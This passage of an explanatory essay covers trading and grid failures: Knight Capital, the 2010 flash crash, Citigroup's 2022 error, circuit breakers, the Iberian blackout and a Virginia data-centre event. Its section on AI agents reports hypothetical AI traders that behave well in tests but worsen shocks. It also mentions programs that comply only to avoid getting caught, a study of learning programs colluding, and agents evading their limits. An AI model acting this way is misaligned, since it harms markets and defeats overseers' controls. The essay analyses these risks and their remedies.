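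On 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which kept buying and selling shares after the customers' orders were complete. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders were complete but did not send this information to the router. While processing 212 customer orders, the router made over 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. It traded more than 397 million shares in 154 companies.

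Installing new code in stages usually limits the damage it can do, but this didn't help Knight because the programme that used the flag opened only after the last stage.

Starting at about 8:01 that morning, almost an hour and a half before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". These emails could have warned staff of the problem, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

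Most of Knight's controls examined orders before they reached the router. None compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, an independent check that would have exposed the fault. One control blocked prices more than 9.5% away from the market, but it didn't apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the opening. The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing cut off the router when the account passed it. Knight's unwanted positions grew to about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit.

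Senior staff noticed the account filling up as soon as the market opened. Their monitoring program gave no alarm, did not display the account's limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held shares from other sources, so staff could not quickly tell what was wrong. Knight had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system, and its technicians looked for the problem while the router kept trading. At one point they went back to the previous version of the software, a common fallback, by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Flagged orders then started Power Peg on those servers too, which spread the fault to all eight.

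Knight had missed an earlier chance to find the gap. In October 2011 one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend drill and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without considering whether others could also send out wrong orders. Its compliance staff mostly listed Knight's existing controls and confirmed that they worked. Daniel Hawke, who ran the regulator's market abuse unit, said in a press release from the SEC (2013) that firms should ask, for every component, what would happen if it malfunctioned.

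Some of the missing safeguards would have been easy to add. A second technician could have checked the eight servers quickly without slowing any trades, so the case is weak evidence that Knight gave up safety to gain efficiency. But speed did make the mistake expensive, because a clerk placing the same wrong orders by telephone would have managed only a few dozen before someone noticed.

### Why most of the loss stayed at Knight

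Knight traded with its own money and had to honour the trades. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares in another 74 companies that it didn't own and now had to buy. Knight lost over $460 million on these positions, or about 7% of their value. The traders on the other side of these trades usually gained what Knight lost.

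Knight's trading also changed the prices some other investors got, for better or worse. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading. But Knight's purchases and sales were nearly equal in value, so they did not push the whole market in one direction. Its rivals' computers were also working normally.

Knight's capital, the money its owners had put at risk, was barely large enough to keep the loss inside the firm. Outside investors rescued Knight with $400 million a few days later, and by July 2013 it had merged with a competitor. If the loss had been several times larger, Knight might have been unable to pay for its trades. A clearing house stands between buyers and sellers and holds money for such cases, but it collects that money from other trading firms, so they would have borne some of the loss.

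### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Two years earlier, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour, although no program malfunctioned as Knight's did. At the lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points, then its largest drop within a day (CNN Money, 2010). The main official account is a joint report by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures.

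The trouble started when a big investor set out to sell 75,000 *E-mini* contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The timeline combines the joint report, as summarised in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, with details from the Institute for Financial Markets (IFM, 2011).

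| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | The investor's program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-mini falls about 3%, and a fund that follows the same index falls with it |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | Fast traders buy and sell over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to what they hold |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computer pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini soon begins to recover |

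The program sold at a rate equal to 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale had lasted. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of the same size by the same investor, which was adjusted for price and time, had taken more than five hours.

Trading volume was a poor guide to demand because it rose when the same contracts changed hands repeatedly. Suppose long-term investors trade 20,000 contracts in a minute and the program sells 1,800 in the next. If fast traders pass contracts among themselves until the minute's volume reaches 60,000, the program sells 5,400, even though no more people want to own them. The regulators compared this rapid passing of contracts to a game of hot potato. Gary Gensler, then the chairman of the CFTC, explained in Euromoney's *Securities trading* that the market could absorb the order only if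 buyers were willing to hold the contracts for more than a few seconds.

The fast traders held too few contracts at a time to absorb the investor's sale. Their sixteen accounts made almost a third of all E-mini trades that day, over 1.4 million contracts, but together they rarely held more than about 3,000, or 4% of what the investor wanted to sell. On a calm day, such small holdings are enough because another buyer soon arrives. On 6 May, the fast traders bought some of the first contracts and then sold them into a falling market. Buy orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning.

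The fall spread to ordinary shares through traders who profit from price gaps. When the E-mini became cheaper than the shares it represents, they bought the E-mini and sold the shares. This trading usually keeps prices in the two markets in line, and here it pushed share prices down.

Many firms' programs then stopped trading, as designed, so that staff could check whether the strange prices were real. This protected each firm, but so many stopped at once that some shares had almost no buyers, much as the robotaxis that stopped for safety in Wuhan together blocked the roads. The only orders left for some shares were placeholders at absurd prices, which market makers had entered because the rules required them to quote something. Over 20,000 trades took place at prices more than 60% away from those of minutes before, some at a cent and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these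 trades.

### How much did one seller cause?

The regulators did not name the investor, but news reports identified it as Waddell & Reed, a fund company in Kansas. According to CNN Money, the company said it was one of possibly 250 investors trading the contract that day and had not meant to disrupt anything. Its 75,000 contracts were under 2% of the day's trading. Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, concluded in his statement *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". Bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day, and buyers were already scarce when the large sale began.

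The 2% figure makes the sale look smaller than it was, because so much of the trading consisted of contracts going back and forth. A better comparison includes only traders who intended to keep what they bought or to stay out once they had sold. Between 2:32 and 2:45, the sellers in this group sold over 80,000 contracts more than they bought. The buyers took only about 50,000, which left a gap of about 30,000. The investor's program sold about 35,000 contracts in those minutes. That was less than half of the selling, but without it the gap might have been small.

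In the next 23 minutes, while the price was recovering, the same kind of seller sold over 110,000 contracts and the same kind of buyer bought them all. Evidently, the market could absorb more selling than had disrupted it, given more time and buyers who had noticed that prices were low.

False information may also have contributed to the crash. Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, pleaded guilty in the United States in 2016 to *spoofing*, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them so that others misjudge supply and demand. Prosecutors said his orders had contributed to the imbalance on the day of the crash. Nobody can rerun the day to find out how much they contributed. Researchers don't have the programs the firms were using or a record of what the human traders were thinking, and many things went wrong at about the same time.

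### Citigroup's mistaken order of May 2022

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London business wanted to sell shares worth $58 million but typed the figure into the units field instead of the value field, creating an order to sell $444 billion of shares. In 2024, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority fined the firm a total of £61.6 million over the incident.

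| Stage | Amount |
|---|---|
| Intended sale | $58 million |
| Order as entered | $444 billion |
| Blocked by Citigroup's controls | $255 billion |
| Passed to a selling program | $189 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

The controls blocked 57% of the order, but the rest was still over 3,000 times the intended amount. No control rejected the order as a whole. A pop-up window showed 711 warnings, but the trader could see only the first few without scrolling and could dismiss them all at once. Like Knight's 97 emails, the warnings informed people but did not automatically stop anything.

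The selling program gave Citigroup more protection because it was designed to spread the sale over the rest of the day. When the trader cancelled, the program had sold less than 1% of what it had received, but that was still 24 times the intended sale. The selling caused a brief plunge in European share prices, with Sweden among the worst affected. British markets were closed for a public holiday, and trading elsewhere was thinner than usual.

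Traders normally spread out a sale to get a better price. Here it also provided slack, because it gave a person time to correct the mistake. The 2010 program sold in proportion to trading volume, so it sold faster just when the market was most disturbed.

### What limits and kill switches can do

A *pre-trade limit* automatically rejects an order before it reaches the exchange if the order is too large, the price is implausible or the order would put the firm over its total risk limit. In November 2010, American regulators adopted a rule requiring such controls, and brokers had to comply from July 2011. Knight's accident happened a year later, and the firm's $12 million penalty was the first under the rule. The rule had not been enough to make Knight install working limits.

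Knight's figures give a rough idea of what one would have achieved. Its positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. The estimates below assume steady growth and the same 7% loss on whatever Knight held when the router stopped.

| Limit that stops the router | Time until it takes effect | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 1 second | $140,000 |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | $7 million |
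| $1 billion | 7 minutes | $69 million |
| No automatic limit | 45 minutes | $460 million |

Even a very high limit would have prevented most of the loss. The account with the $2 million limit also received shares from ordinary business, so a limit that low might have stopped the router on busy days when nothing was wrong. When a firm that handles a tenth of the market stops, many customers are inconvenienced. With a $100 million limit, false alarms would presumably be rare, and the firm would easily survive a real fault.

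A *kill switch* cancels a firm's outstanding orders and blocks new ones. It can stop faults that no limit was designed to catch, but someone has to decide to use it. At Knight, each minute of delay added about $150 million to the firm's positions. An automatic switch doesn't have to wait for that decision. Knight already had one, but it covered only some strategies in a single trading group, stopping them when their losses passed a set amount.

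Stopping is more harmful in a market than at a road junction. A firm that stops trading keeps whatever it has already bought, and the price can go on falling. If the firm is a market maker, its orders also disappear from the order book, so other people's sales move the price further. A *stop-loss*, a safety measure that instructs a program to sell once the price has fallen to a certain level, can do even more harm. If many traders set theirs at similar levels, the first sales push the price down to the next group's level, causing a cascade of further sales.

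### Circuit breakers and the rush to sell before a halt

A *circuit breaker* pauses trading for everyone. The E-mini's exchange had a version meant to prevent the stop-loss cascade. According to IFM, the exchange's computer checked whether the next stop-loss orders would drive the price beyond a permitted range and, if so, paused trading. During the pause, people could still enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange did not carry any out. This gave buyers time to refill the order book before the next sale.

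On 6 May 2010, the five-second pause in E-mini trading came exactly at the contract's lowest price of the day, and the recovery began within moments. This is good evidence that five seconds can be enough to stop a fall when most participants are computers, but it is only one case, and the price was already so low that buyers might have returned anyway. The pause also covered only the E-mini, and many individual shares reached their worst prices after the E-mini had begun to recover.

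The SEC then worked with the exchanges to pause trading in single stocks after large price moves. These pauses prevent trades at absurd prices, but they can also cause confusion. On 24 August 2015, a day of heavy selling, American exchanges imposed nearly 1,300 pauses, many of them on funds that hold a basket of shares. A market maker has trouble judging what such a fund is worth when trading in some of the shares it holds has stopped, so pausing stocks made fund prices less reliable.

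A more basic objection is that people who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it. Suppose trading stops for the day once prices have fallen 7%, and they are down 6%. An investor who must raise cash today can't risk waiting. If enough investors reason this way, their sales cause the halt. This is often called the *magnet effect*, and the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the argument for it in 1994.

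In January 2016, China introduced a stock market circuit breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and ended it for the day after a 7% fall. Both thresholds were reached on the first trading day of the year. Three days later, the market closed for the day less than half an hour after opening, and the authorities suspended the system that night. Investors had other reasons to sell that week, including a falling currency, so the episode doesn't prove that the rule caused the fall. But after the first pause, investors knew that a further drop of two percentage points would end trading for the day, so those who wanted to sell had a reason to do it quickly.

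American exchanges set their thresholds further apart. They pause trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 7% and again after 13%, and close for the day after 20%. In March 2020, when the pandemic reached the United States, they halted trading on four days, and prices didn't reach the second threshold on any of them. This suggests that a wide gap between thresholds makes a panic after reopening less likely, though it doesn't rule out a rush towards the first threshold. The E-mini's pause also avoids most of the problem, because it lasts only seconds and traders gain little by selling ahead of it.

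### AI agents as traders

The programs in all three accidents followed fixed instructions. AI agents could choose their own strategies, and the Bank of England has become more concerned about them over the past year. In October 2025 Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank then saw no risk to the financial system from AI in markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By April 2026 the Bank considered the risks likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", because financial firms intended to use more advanced AI (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*).

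Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, cited a review by market practitioners in her June speech, *Agents of change*. The review indicated that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. Breeden added that this could change quickly, and that having a person approve everything an agent does was unlikely to be realistic. Hall described a similar practice in 2024, when firms used neural networks to find trading ideas but simpler, more predictable programs to carry them out. This gives up some of the networks' flexibility so that people can understand the limits of the program making the trades.

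Hall explains his concern with two imaginary AI traders. The first, "Val", estimates what an asset is worth and buys when it is cheap. Val is good at this, so investors move their money from human traders to Val and programs like it, and prices become more accurate. But a tiny change in a neural network's input can greatly change its output. In a well-known experiment, researchers altered a picture of a panda in a way people could not see, and a network classified it as a gibbon with high confidence. Hall asks whether a small change in prices might likewise turn "buy" into "strong sell". A human supervisor would have great difficulty telling whether the program had made an error or detected something important.

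Hall also expects successful AI traders to become alike. Once firms agree on the best way to build one, nobody has a financial reason to pay for a different kind. As more money follows the same strategy, each trade earns less, and firms borrow more to keep up their profits. Hall saw this happen among human traders in the 1990s. The hedge fund LTCM, whose founders included Nobel laureates, attracted many imitators and nearly collapsed in 1998, and the Federal Reserve had to coordinate a rescue. The example shows how dangerous it is when clever traders all agree, but also that this can happen without AI. He concedes that AI traders might turn out as varied as human ones, and that at first they may make the market more diverse.

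The second trader, "Flo", tries to predict what other traders are about to do. If Flo earns most when the market is unstable, it might learn to make a shock worse. It could still behave well under ordinary conditions, so a firm that tested it only under those conditions would find nothing wrong. Hall recommends testing such programs against deliberately difficult scenarios and alongside other learning programs. He also suggests training them to follow the regulators' rule book, and checking that they have learned to comply for its own sake and not just to avoid getting caught.

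There is some experimental evidence that trading programs can learn harmful behaviour without being told to. Hall summarises a study by Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, who let learning programs trade in a simulated market. In some settings the programs earned almost as much as a cartel would. When prices contained little random noise, each program held back as long as the others did, and a suspicious price movement set off a punishment. When there was a lot of noise, they all learned to trade too cautiously, which had much the same effect.

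This collusion made prices less informative and the market less liquid. It would therefore leave the market less able to absorb another failure, even though every program is doing what its training rewarded. The market was simulated and the programs were much simpler than current AI agents, so the study shows that such behaviour is possible but not how common it would be. Hall returned to the subject in November 2026, warning that agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026).

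### One rogue agent, or many that react alike

An AI version of the Knight accident would involve one agent trading wildly while the rest behave normally. The firm's own limits can handle that whatever the cause, because they count orders and money, which works equally well for old code and for a neural network. An agent that could change or evade its limits would be harder to handle, so the limits should run on a separate system that the agent cannot alter.

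Those limits offer little protection if many agents sell for the same reason. In an invented example, 100 agents each trade for a different firm. In a typical minute, each buys or sells about $1 million more than it takes the other side of. If *σ* is that typical amount, *n* is the number of agents and *ρ* is the correlation between any two of them, the typical imbalance for the whole group is

*σ* × √(*n* × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*))

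| Correlation between agents | Typical imbalance |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | $10 million |
| 0.1 | $33 million |
| 0.5 | $71 million |
| 1 (identical) | $100 million |

When agents trade independently, most of their sales are matched by other agents' purchases. A correlation of only 0.1 between their trades more than triples the amount that outside buyers must absorb. Yet each agent trades about $1 million a minute, as before, so the change would not trip any firm's limits. The correlation may also be low on ordinary days and jump in a crisis, when every agent reads the same alarming news. Past trading data would then make the group look safer than it is.

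Regulators have to look at the market as a whole to detect this. Breeden said that the Bank was working with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to simulate AI traders and learn which design features lead to herding. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank had earlier pointed to such tests when it rejected a charge by members of Parliament that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. Breeden also raised the possibility of market-wide kill switches that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse. The objection to circuit breakers would also apply to kill switches, possibly more strongly, because an AI trader could learn to predict the halt and sell just before it.

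The Bank's committee returned to the subject in November and examined what happens when many agents respond to similar information or interact across firms, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says recent incidents have illustrated how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them. That remark is about AI agents in general, and none of the Bank's warnings describes a market crash that AI agents caused. The report also points to deeper connections between financial firms through common technologies and providers. For example, competing firms may rent the same model and so all depend on it.

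Using different models would reduce this risk, but a firm that chose the second-best model for the sake of variety would bear the whole cost, while most of the benefit would go to its competitors. In the cost equation from the first section, much of the harm *H* falls on other people, so each firm will tend to choose a smaller margin than the market needs. Knight had a strong reason to install better limits because it paid for its own accident, but no single firm has a comparable reason to use a different model from the rest.

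## Power grids and the Iberian blackout of 2025

Unlike a stock market, an electricity grid needs a planner, because supply must match demand at every moment and each line can carry only so much power. Grid operators use *central dispatch*, in which a program takes the expected demand, the price of each power plant's output and the capacity of each line, and finds the cheapest way to meet demand within the lines' limits. In Spain, a market first selects the cheapest plants, and the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, then changes the selection where it would be unsafe.

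On its own, such a program would load the lines from cheap plants to their limits. The *N-1 rule* prevents this by requiring the grid to be able to survive the loss of any one line, transformer or power plant, so the program must leave some capacity unused.

### What the N-1 rule costs

Suppose a city uses 900 megawatts (MW). Two lines bring in cheap power and can carry 500 MW each. A local plant can also supply power, for €30 more per megawatt-hour.

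Without the rule, the program imports all 900 MW, 450 on each line. If one line fails, the other has to carry all 900 MW, 80% more than its limit. Protective equipment then disconnects that line too, and the whole city loses power. With the rule, the city can import only 500 MW, because either line must be able to carry all the imports alone. The local plant has to generate the other 400 MW, which costs an extra 400 × €30 = €12,000 an hour, or about €105 million a year if demand and prices never change.

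With *n* equal lines of capacity *C*, imports can't exceed (*n* − 1) × *C*, so 1/*n* of the total capacity stays idle. That is half with two lines, a quarter with four and a tenth with ten, so a grid with more parallel lines gets the same protection with a smaller share idle. Real lines share power unevenly, which can raise the idle share. But a line can often run above its normal limit for some minutes, and an operator who can start the local plant in that time doesn't have to keep it running.

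The buffer is worth €12,000 an hour only if the blackouts it prevents would cost more. Suppose customers lose €10,000 per megawatt-hour of lost supply and power returns after two hours. A blackout of the city then costs €18 million, as much as 1,500 hours of the buffer. On these invented figures, the rule is worth its cost only if a line failure would otherwise black out the city at least once every two months or so. The case for the rule is stronger in a large grid, where an overload can spread from line to line and black out whole regions. The rule does not depend on how often lines fail. It requires protection against the loss of any single line, however unlikely, but not against the loss of two at once, which makes it a simple kind of robust optimization.

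### Voltage and reactive power

Excessive voltage, not overloaded lines, caused the blackout that hit Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. As the voltage rose, power plants disconnected to protect themselves. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains the physics for readers without technical training.

In an alternating-current grid, coils and capacitors store a little energy and return it twice in every cycle. *Reactive power* measures this back-and-forth flow, which does no useful work but affects the voltage. By convention, coils consume reactive power and capacitors produce it. Consuming it lowers the voltage, and producing it raises the voltage. Reactive power doesn't travel well over long distances, so operators have to control it locally.

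A power line behaves like both a capacitor and a coil. Roughly, its net production of reactive power is

*Q* = *b* × *V*² − *x* × *I*²

Here *V* is the voltage, *I* is the current, and *b* and *x* depend on the line. The voltage changes little from hour to hour, but the current changes a lot, so a line consumes reactive power when it is heavily loaded and produces it when lightly loaded. When a solar farm in an exporting region disconnects, the lines out of the region carry less current, and the voltage can rise. It rises further if the farm was consuming reactive power.

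Spain had three main ways to hold the voltage down, and each had a weakness that day.

| Equipment | How it lowers the voltage | Weakness on 28 April |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional power plants | Adjust their consumption of reactive power automatically | Several consumed less than required |
| Wind and solar plants | Consume reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output | Did not respond to the voltage |
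| Reactors (large coils) | Consume reactive power when staff connect them | Too slow, because staff had to decide and switch by hand |

Wind and solar plants can respond to the voltage if their settings allow it. In Portugal, those above 1 MW do.

### Ninety seconds on 28 April

ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate the blackout. The panel published its final report on 20 March 2026. The timeline comes from the panel's press briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), with details from Bialek.

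| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | Power and voltage in Iberia start to swing back and forth, for about five minutes |
| 12:19 | A slower swing between Iberia and eastern Europe starts, and lasts about three minutes |
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large wind and solar plants reduce their output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, and the grid loses 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect (727 MW) |
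| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect (928 MW) |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco have disconnected |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

Operators stopped the swings with standard measures. They reconnected ten lines, cut exports to France and disconnected some reactors. All three measures also raised the voltage, because the first two reduced the current on each line and the third removed equipment that consumed reactive power. The voltage stayed within Spain's limits but had less room to rise further.

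The 500 MW drop raised the voltage again. The plants' consumption of reactive power was tied to their output, so it fell too. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) estimates that fall at about 100 megavolt-amperes reactive (Mvar). Small generators, including rooftop solar panels, were also disconnecting, and local network companies couldn't see this as it happened. The transformer near Granada was consuming 165 Mvar when its protection disconnected it, and losing that consumption raised the voltage for the plants still connected. More of them then disconnected, and each disconnection raised the voltage for the rest.

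The three large losses totaled 2,010 MW within 20 seconds, or about 8% of what Spain was using. A few seconds later the rest of the supply was gone. Digital Substation, a trade publication, puts the total loss at 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal, which was all the demand in both countries. About 55 million people lost power. It took about 12 hours to fully restore power in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

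Automatic *load shedding* also did not help. When plants disconnect and the grid's frequency falls, this system cuts off some customers so that demand matches the remaining supply. But the customers' equipment had been consuming reactive power and drawing current through the lines, so disconnecting it raised the voltage further. Bialek adds that blocking the load shedding would not have saved the grid. Engineers had long worried mostly about voltages that are too low, and Europe had never had a blackout of this kind. The grid's defences, like the firebreaks in Carlson and Doyle's forest, were where designers expected trouble.

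In the final stage, the voltage was more than 10% above its nominal level for only 16 seconds, according to a section of the panel's report reproduced in gruizlegal's *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal* (2026). Europe's scale for classifying grid incidents counts high voltage as a violation only after it has lasted 30 seconds.

The lines to France disconnected, which kept the disturbance from spreading to the rest of Europe. Portugal had no such separation from Spain and lost power too, even though it had no voltage problem of its own and none of its generators disconnected before 12:33:18.

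### Was one component to blame?

ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) identifies no single cause. It lists swings in the grid, gaps in voltage control, rapid reductions in output, generators disconnecting and uneven means of stabilising the system. The equipment involved was conventional, mostly relays (devices that disconnect equipment when a measurement passes a set level) and controllers with fixed rules.

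At the start, the controls of a single plant, which Red Eléctrica places in Badajoz, misbehaved and caused the 12:03 swing. Red Eléctrica says this swing may have provoked the one at 12:19. The countermeasures raised the voltage, and high voltage disconnected the plants. The link from the faulty controller to the blackout is weak, however, because the swings had ended about ten minutes before the collapse and the grid could have survived a higher voltage if its other defences had worked. The case is closer to what Perrow calls a system accident than to the failure of a single part, although most of the weaknesses that combined were already known.

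Efficiency only partly explains the blackout. Bialek writes that ten conventional power stations were providing voltage support, fewer than usual because of a fire at one plant, and that few of them were in the south-west, where most of the wind and solar plants are. A replacement plant did not connect in time. Running more conventional plants would have cost more than using wind and solar. But Spain also had plenty of unused capacity to control voltage, which it could not bring into use within a minute. At 12:32, about 42% of the capacity of Spain's shunt reactors, which lower voltage, was disconnected, and staff could not connect it quickly enough. In France, about half the reactors can connect automatically if the voltage rises fast. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from a British energy research centre, says that the wind and solar plants could also have controlled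 voltage, but nobody had required them to.

### How a grid can pass the N-1 check and still collapse

According to Digital Substation's summary of the final report, all the grid operators' joint calculations that morning showed the system met the N-1 rule. Red Eléctrica (2026) said in a press release on the day of the report that the system met the security criteria as a whole. The grid later collapsed completely within a minute and a half.

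An invented example shows how this can happen. A grid runs at 430 kilovolts (kV), its upper limit is 435, and losing any one plant raises the voltage by 4. The grid passes a check of single losses because the voltage would reach only 434. But suppose the relay at one plant is set to disconnect it at 433 instead of the correct 437. If another plant fails, the voltage rises to 434 and this plant disconnects too. That raises the voltage to 438, which is high enough to disconnect the plants with correct settings, and each disconnection raises it further. If that one relay had been set correctly, the grid would have lost only the plant that failed. The wrong setting would also have done no harm if the voltage had started at 418.

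Spain's rules allow up to 435 kV on the main 400 kV grid, while Portugal's limit is 420 kV. The panel lists the small gap between Spain's limit and the voltage at which plants disconnect among the causes of the blackout. It also found that many protection settings broke the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. Plants were disconnecting while the voltage on the main grid was still below 435 kV, and it was only 417.9 kV near Granada when the transformer there tripped.

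Albustami and Taha explain that the usual check calculates flows and voltages only on the main grid, after it has settled following the loss of one component. A plant's relay often measures the voltage inside the plant or on the far side of a transformer, where it can be higher. The check also does not account for response time, so it treats a reactor that staff switch by hand the same as an electronic device that responds in a fraction of a second. Only fast automatic equipment could have limited the voltage in the last 38 seconds.

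Red Eléctrica argues that the N-1 rule covers one failure, whereas at least nine incorrect disconnections made this "at least an N-9". That is a fair description of what the rule covers, but it suggests nine independent failures, and the disconnections had a common cause. An N-1 check is meant to ensure that the first loss doesn't cause another. The check used here couldn't ensure that because it left out the mechanism that linked the disconnections.

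Albustami and Taha have built a program that estimates, for each possible event, the voltage at every relay before slow controls can respond, and predicts which plants will disconnect next. When it can, it also finds the cheapest fast action that would prevent this. They tested it on four standard model grids and on a larger one with 2,000 nodes, where they recreated the mechanism of the Iberian blackout. The program flagged every event that caused a further disconnection within the time it examined, and no plant it classified as safe later disconnected. These tests were simulations, and the program needs to know the relay settings. Where they are missing, it reports that it can't classify the plant as safe. Many relays in Spain had settings that didn't match the rules, so collecting accurate settings might have exposed part of the problem before anyone ran the program.

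### The grid operator against the generators

The panel did not assign legal responsibility, and the companies have disputed it since. Red Eléctrica says that it "did not fail" and blames the generators, which it says disconnected when they should have stayed on and consumed too little reactive power. It cites simulations by panel members from outside the company, in which the blackout would not have happened if certain conventional plants had consumed more reactive power. It also says it had scheduled enough conventional plants. Red Eléctrica (2025) counted more than 40 conventional generating units with a duty to control voltage. That count includes hydroelectric units and is not comparable with Bialek's ten power stations.

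Power companies blame the generation schedule for the blackout. Marina Serrano, president of their association Aelec, said that Red Eléctrica ran the grid that day with the year's lowest level of conventional (synchronous) generation and had not corrected a known weakness in voltage control despite many warnings, according to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026). In support of the claim about warnings, EPRI, an American electricity research institute, found that Spain had faced persistent overvoltage, with repeated breaches of the limits and frequent disconnections. But UKERC notes that Red Eléctrica had identified the lack of voltage control by wind and solar plants and was waiting for regulators to approve new rules.

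pv magazine reported that Spain's government blamed both the operator, for poor planning, and generators that did not perform as required. This seems the most reasonable reading, because each side can name something the other could have done to prevent the blackout, and both may be right. Red Eléctrica's press release also omits the reactors that staff had to connect by hand, an item on the panel's list that the generators did not control.

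The Spanish regulator, the CNMC, opened its cases in April 2026. Three of them, including those against Red Eléctrica's parent company, Redeia, and the power company Iberdrola, allege "very serious" breaches. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reports that the regulator had calculated its first fines, for minor infringements, by early December. Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026) reports that it expects to close about fifty cases by March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last.

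Financial incentives are part of the problem. Bialek notes that Spain had no penalty for plants that failed to consume the reactive power they were supposed to. The grid operator's incentives also work against safety. In November 2026 the regulator, the CNMC, cut Red Eléctrica's bonus for running the grid in 2025 by 84%, partly because it had used so much more gas generation to stabilise the system, according to Economía Digital's *La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas* (2026). The CNMC is also investigating the company over the blackout, which the generators blame on too little conventional generation. Both decisions may be justified, since an operator can waste money on safety, but an operator in that position has to guess how much slack the regulator wants.

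### What the panel recommended

Most of the panel's recommendations would make existing equipment respond faster or more predictably. As Digital Substation summarises them, all generators should adjust to the voltage, and 400 kV grids across Europe should stay between 380 and 420 kV, which would turn Spain's extra 15 kV of operating range into a buffer. Operators should track their reactive power reserves, and every plant should check its protection settings. The panel also wants automatic detection of swings, defence plans that can handle fast voltage changes, and better coordination between operators and generators.

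The technology for wind and solar plants to control voltage already exists. The panel's spokespersons said voltage control had not been mandatory because overvoltage had never caused such an incident, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring*. They want it to be mandatory for new generating equipment. In Spain, Red Eléctrica began authorising wind and solar plants to control voltage in October 2025, and further rules followed in 2026. This is probably a much cheaper buffer than extra gas plants, because the wind and solar plants are running anyway. However, a plant at full output has no capacity left in its electronics for reactive power, so it would have to sell slightly less electricity to provide it.

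### Data centres that left the grid together

In Spain, each generator that disconnected made conditions worse for the next. *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes a different failure in Virginia on 10 July 2024, when many customers disconnected at once because their equipment followed similar rules. The review is by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for grids in the United States and much of Canada.

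At about 7 pm a surge protector failed on a 230 kV line and caused a short circuit. The line disconnected within a twentieth of a second, then automatically tried to reconnect. Lines are set up this way because most short circuits, such as a branch touching a wire, soon clear. This one was permanent, so the three attempts at each end of the line resulted in six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lasted between 42 and 66 milliseconds and cut the nearby voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal. The grid's own protection worked correctly every time.

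Data centres switch to batteries when the grid voltage dips and switch back when it recovers. But many also count the dips, and after three within about a minute, they move to their backup supply and stay there until somebody switches them back by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand then left the grid and did not return for hours. In total, the grid lost around 1,500 MW of demand, all of it from data centres.

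The load came from about 60 connection points at 25 to 30 substations, and the largest accounted for only 85 MW (Bauer, *Data Center Event*, NERC, 2025). Each was too small to worry a planner who checks for the loss of one element at a time. One short circuit took them all off the grid because their counters had similar settings. No counter was faulty, and each data centre protected its computers as intended. The attempts to reconnect the line were also reasonable, but nobody had compared them with the counter settings.

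The grid coped easily. When demand suddenly disappears, frequency and voltage both rise. The frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz, up from the usual 60, and the voltage at 7% above normal. Operators lowered the voltage by disconnecting capacitors. But NERC pointed out that planners had prepared for the sudden loss of large power plants, not large customers, and warned that the risk would grow with the number of data centres.

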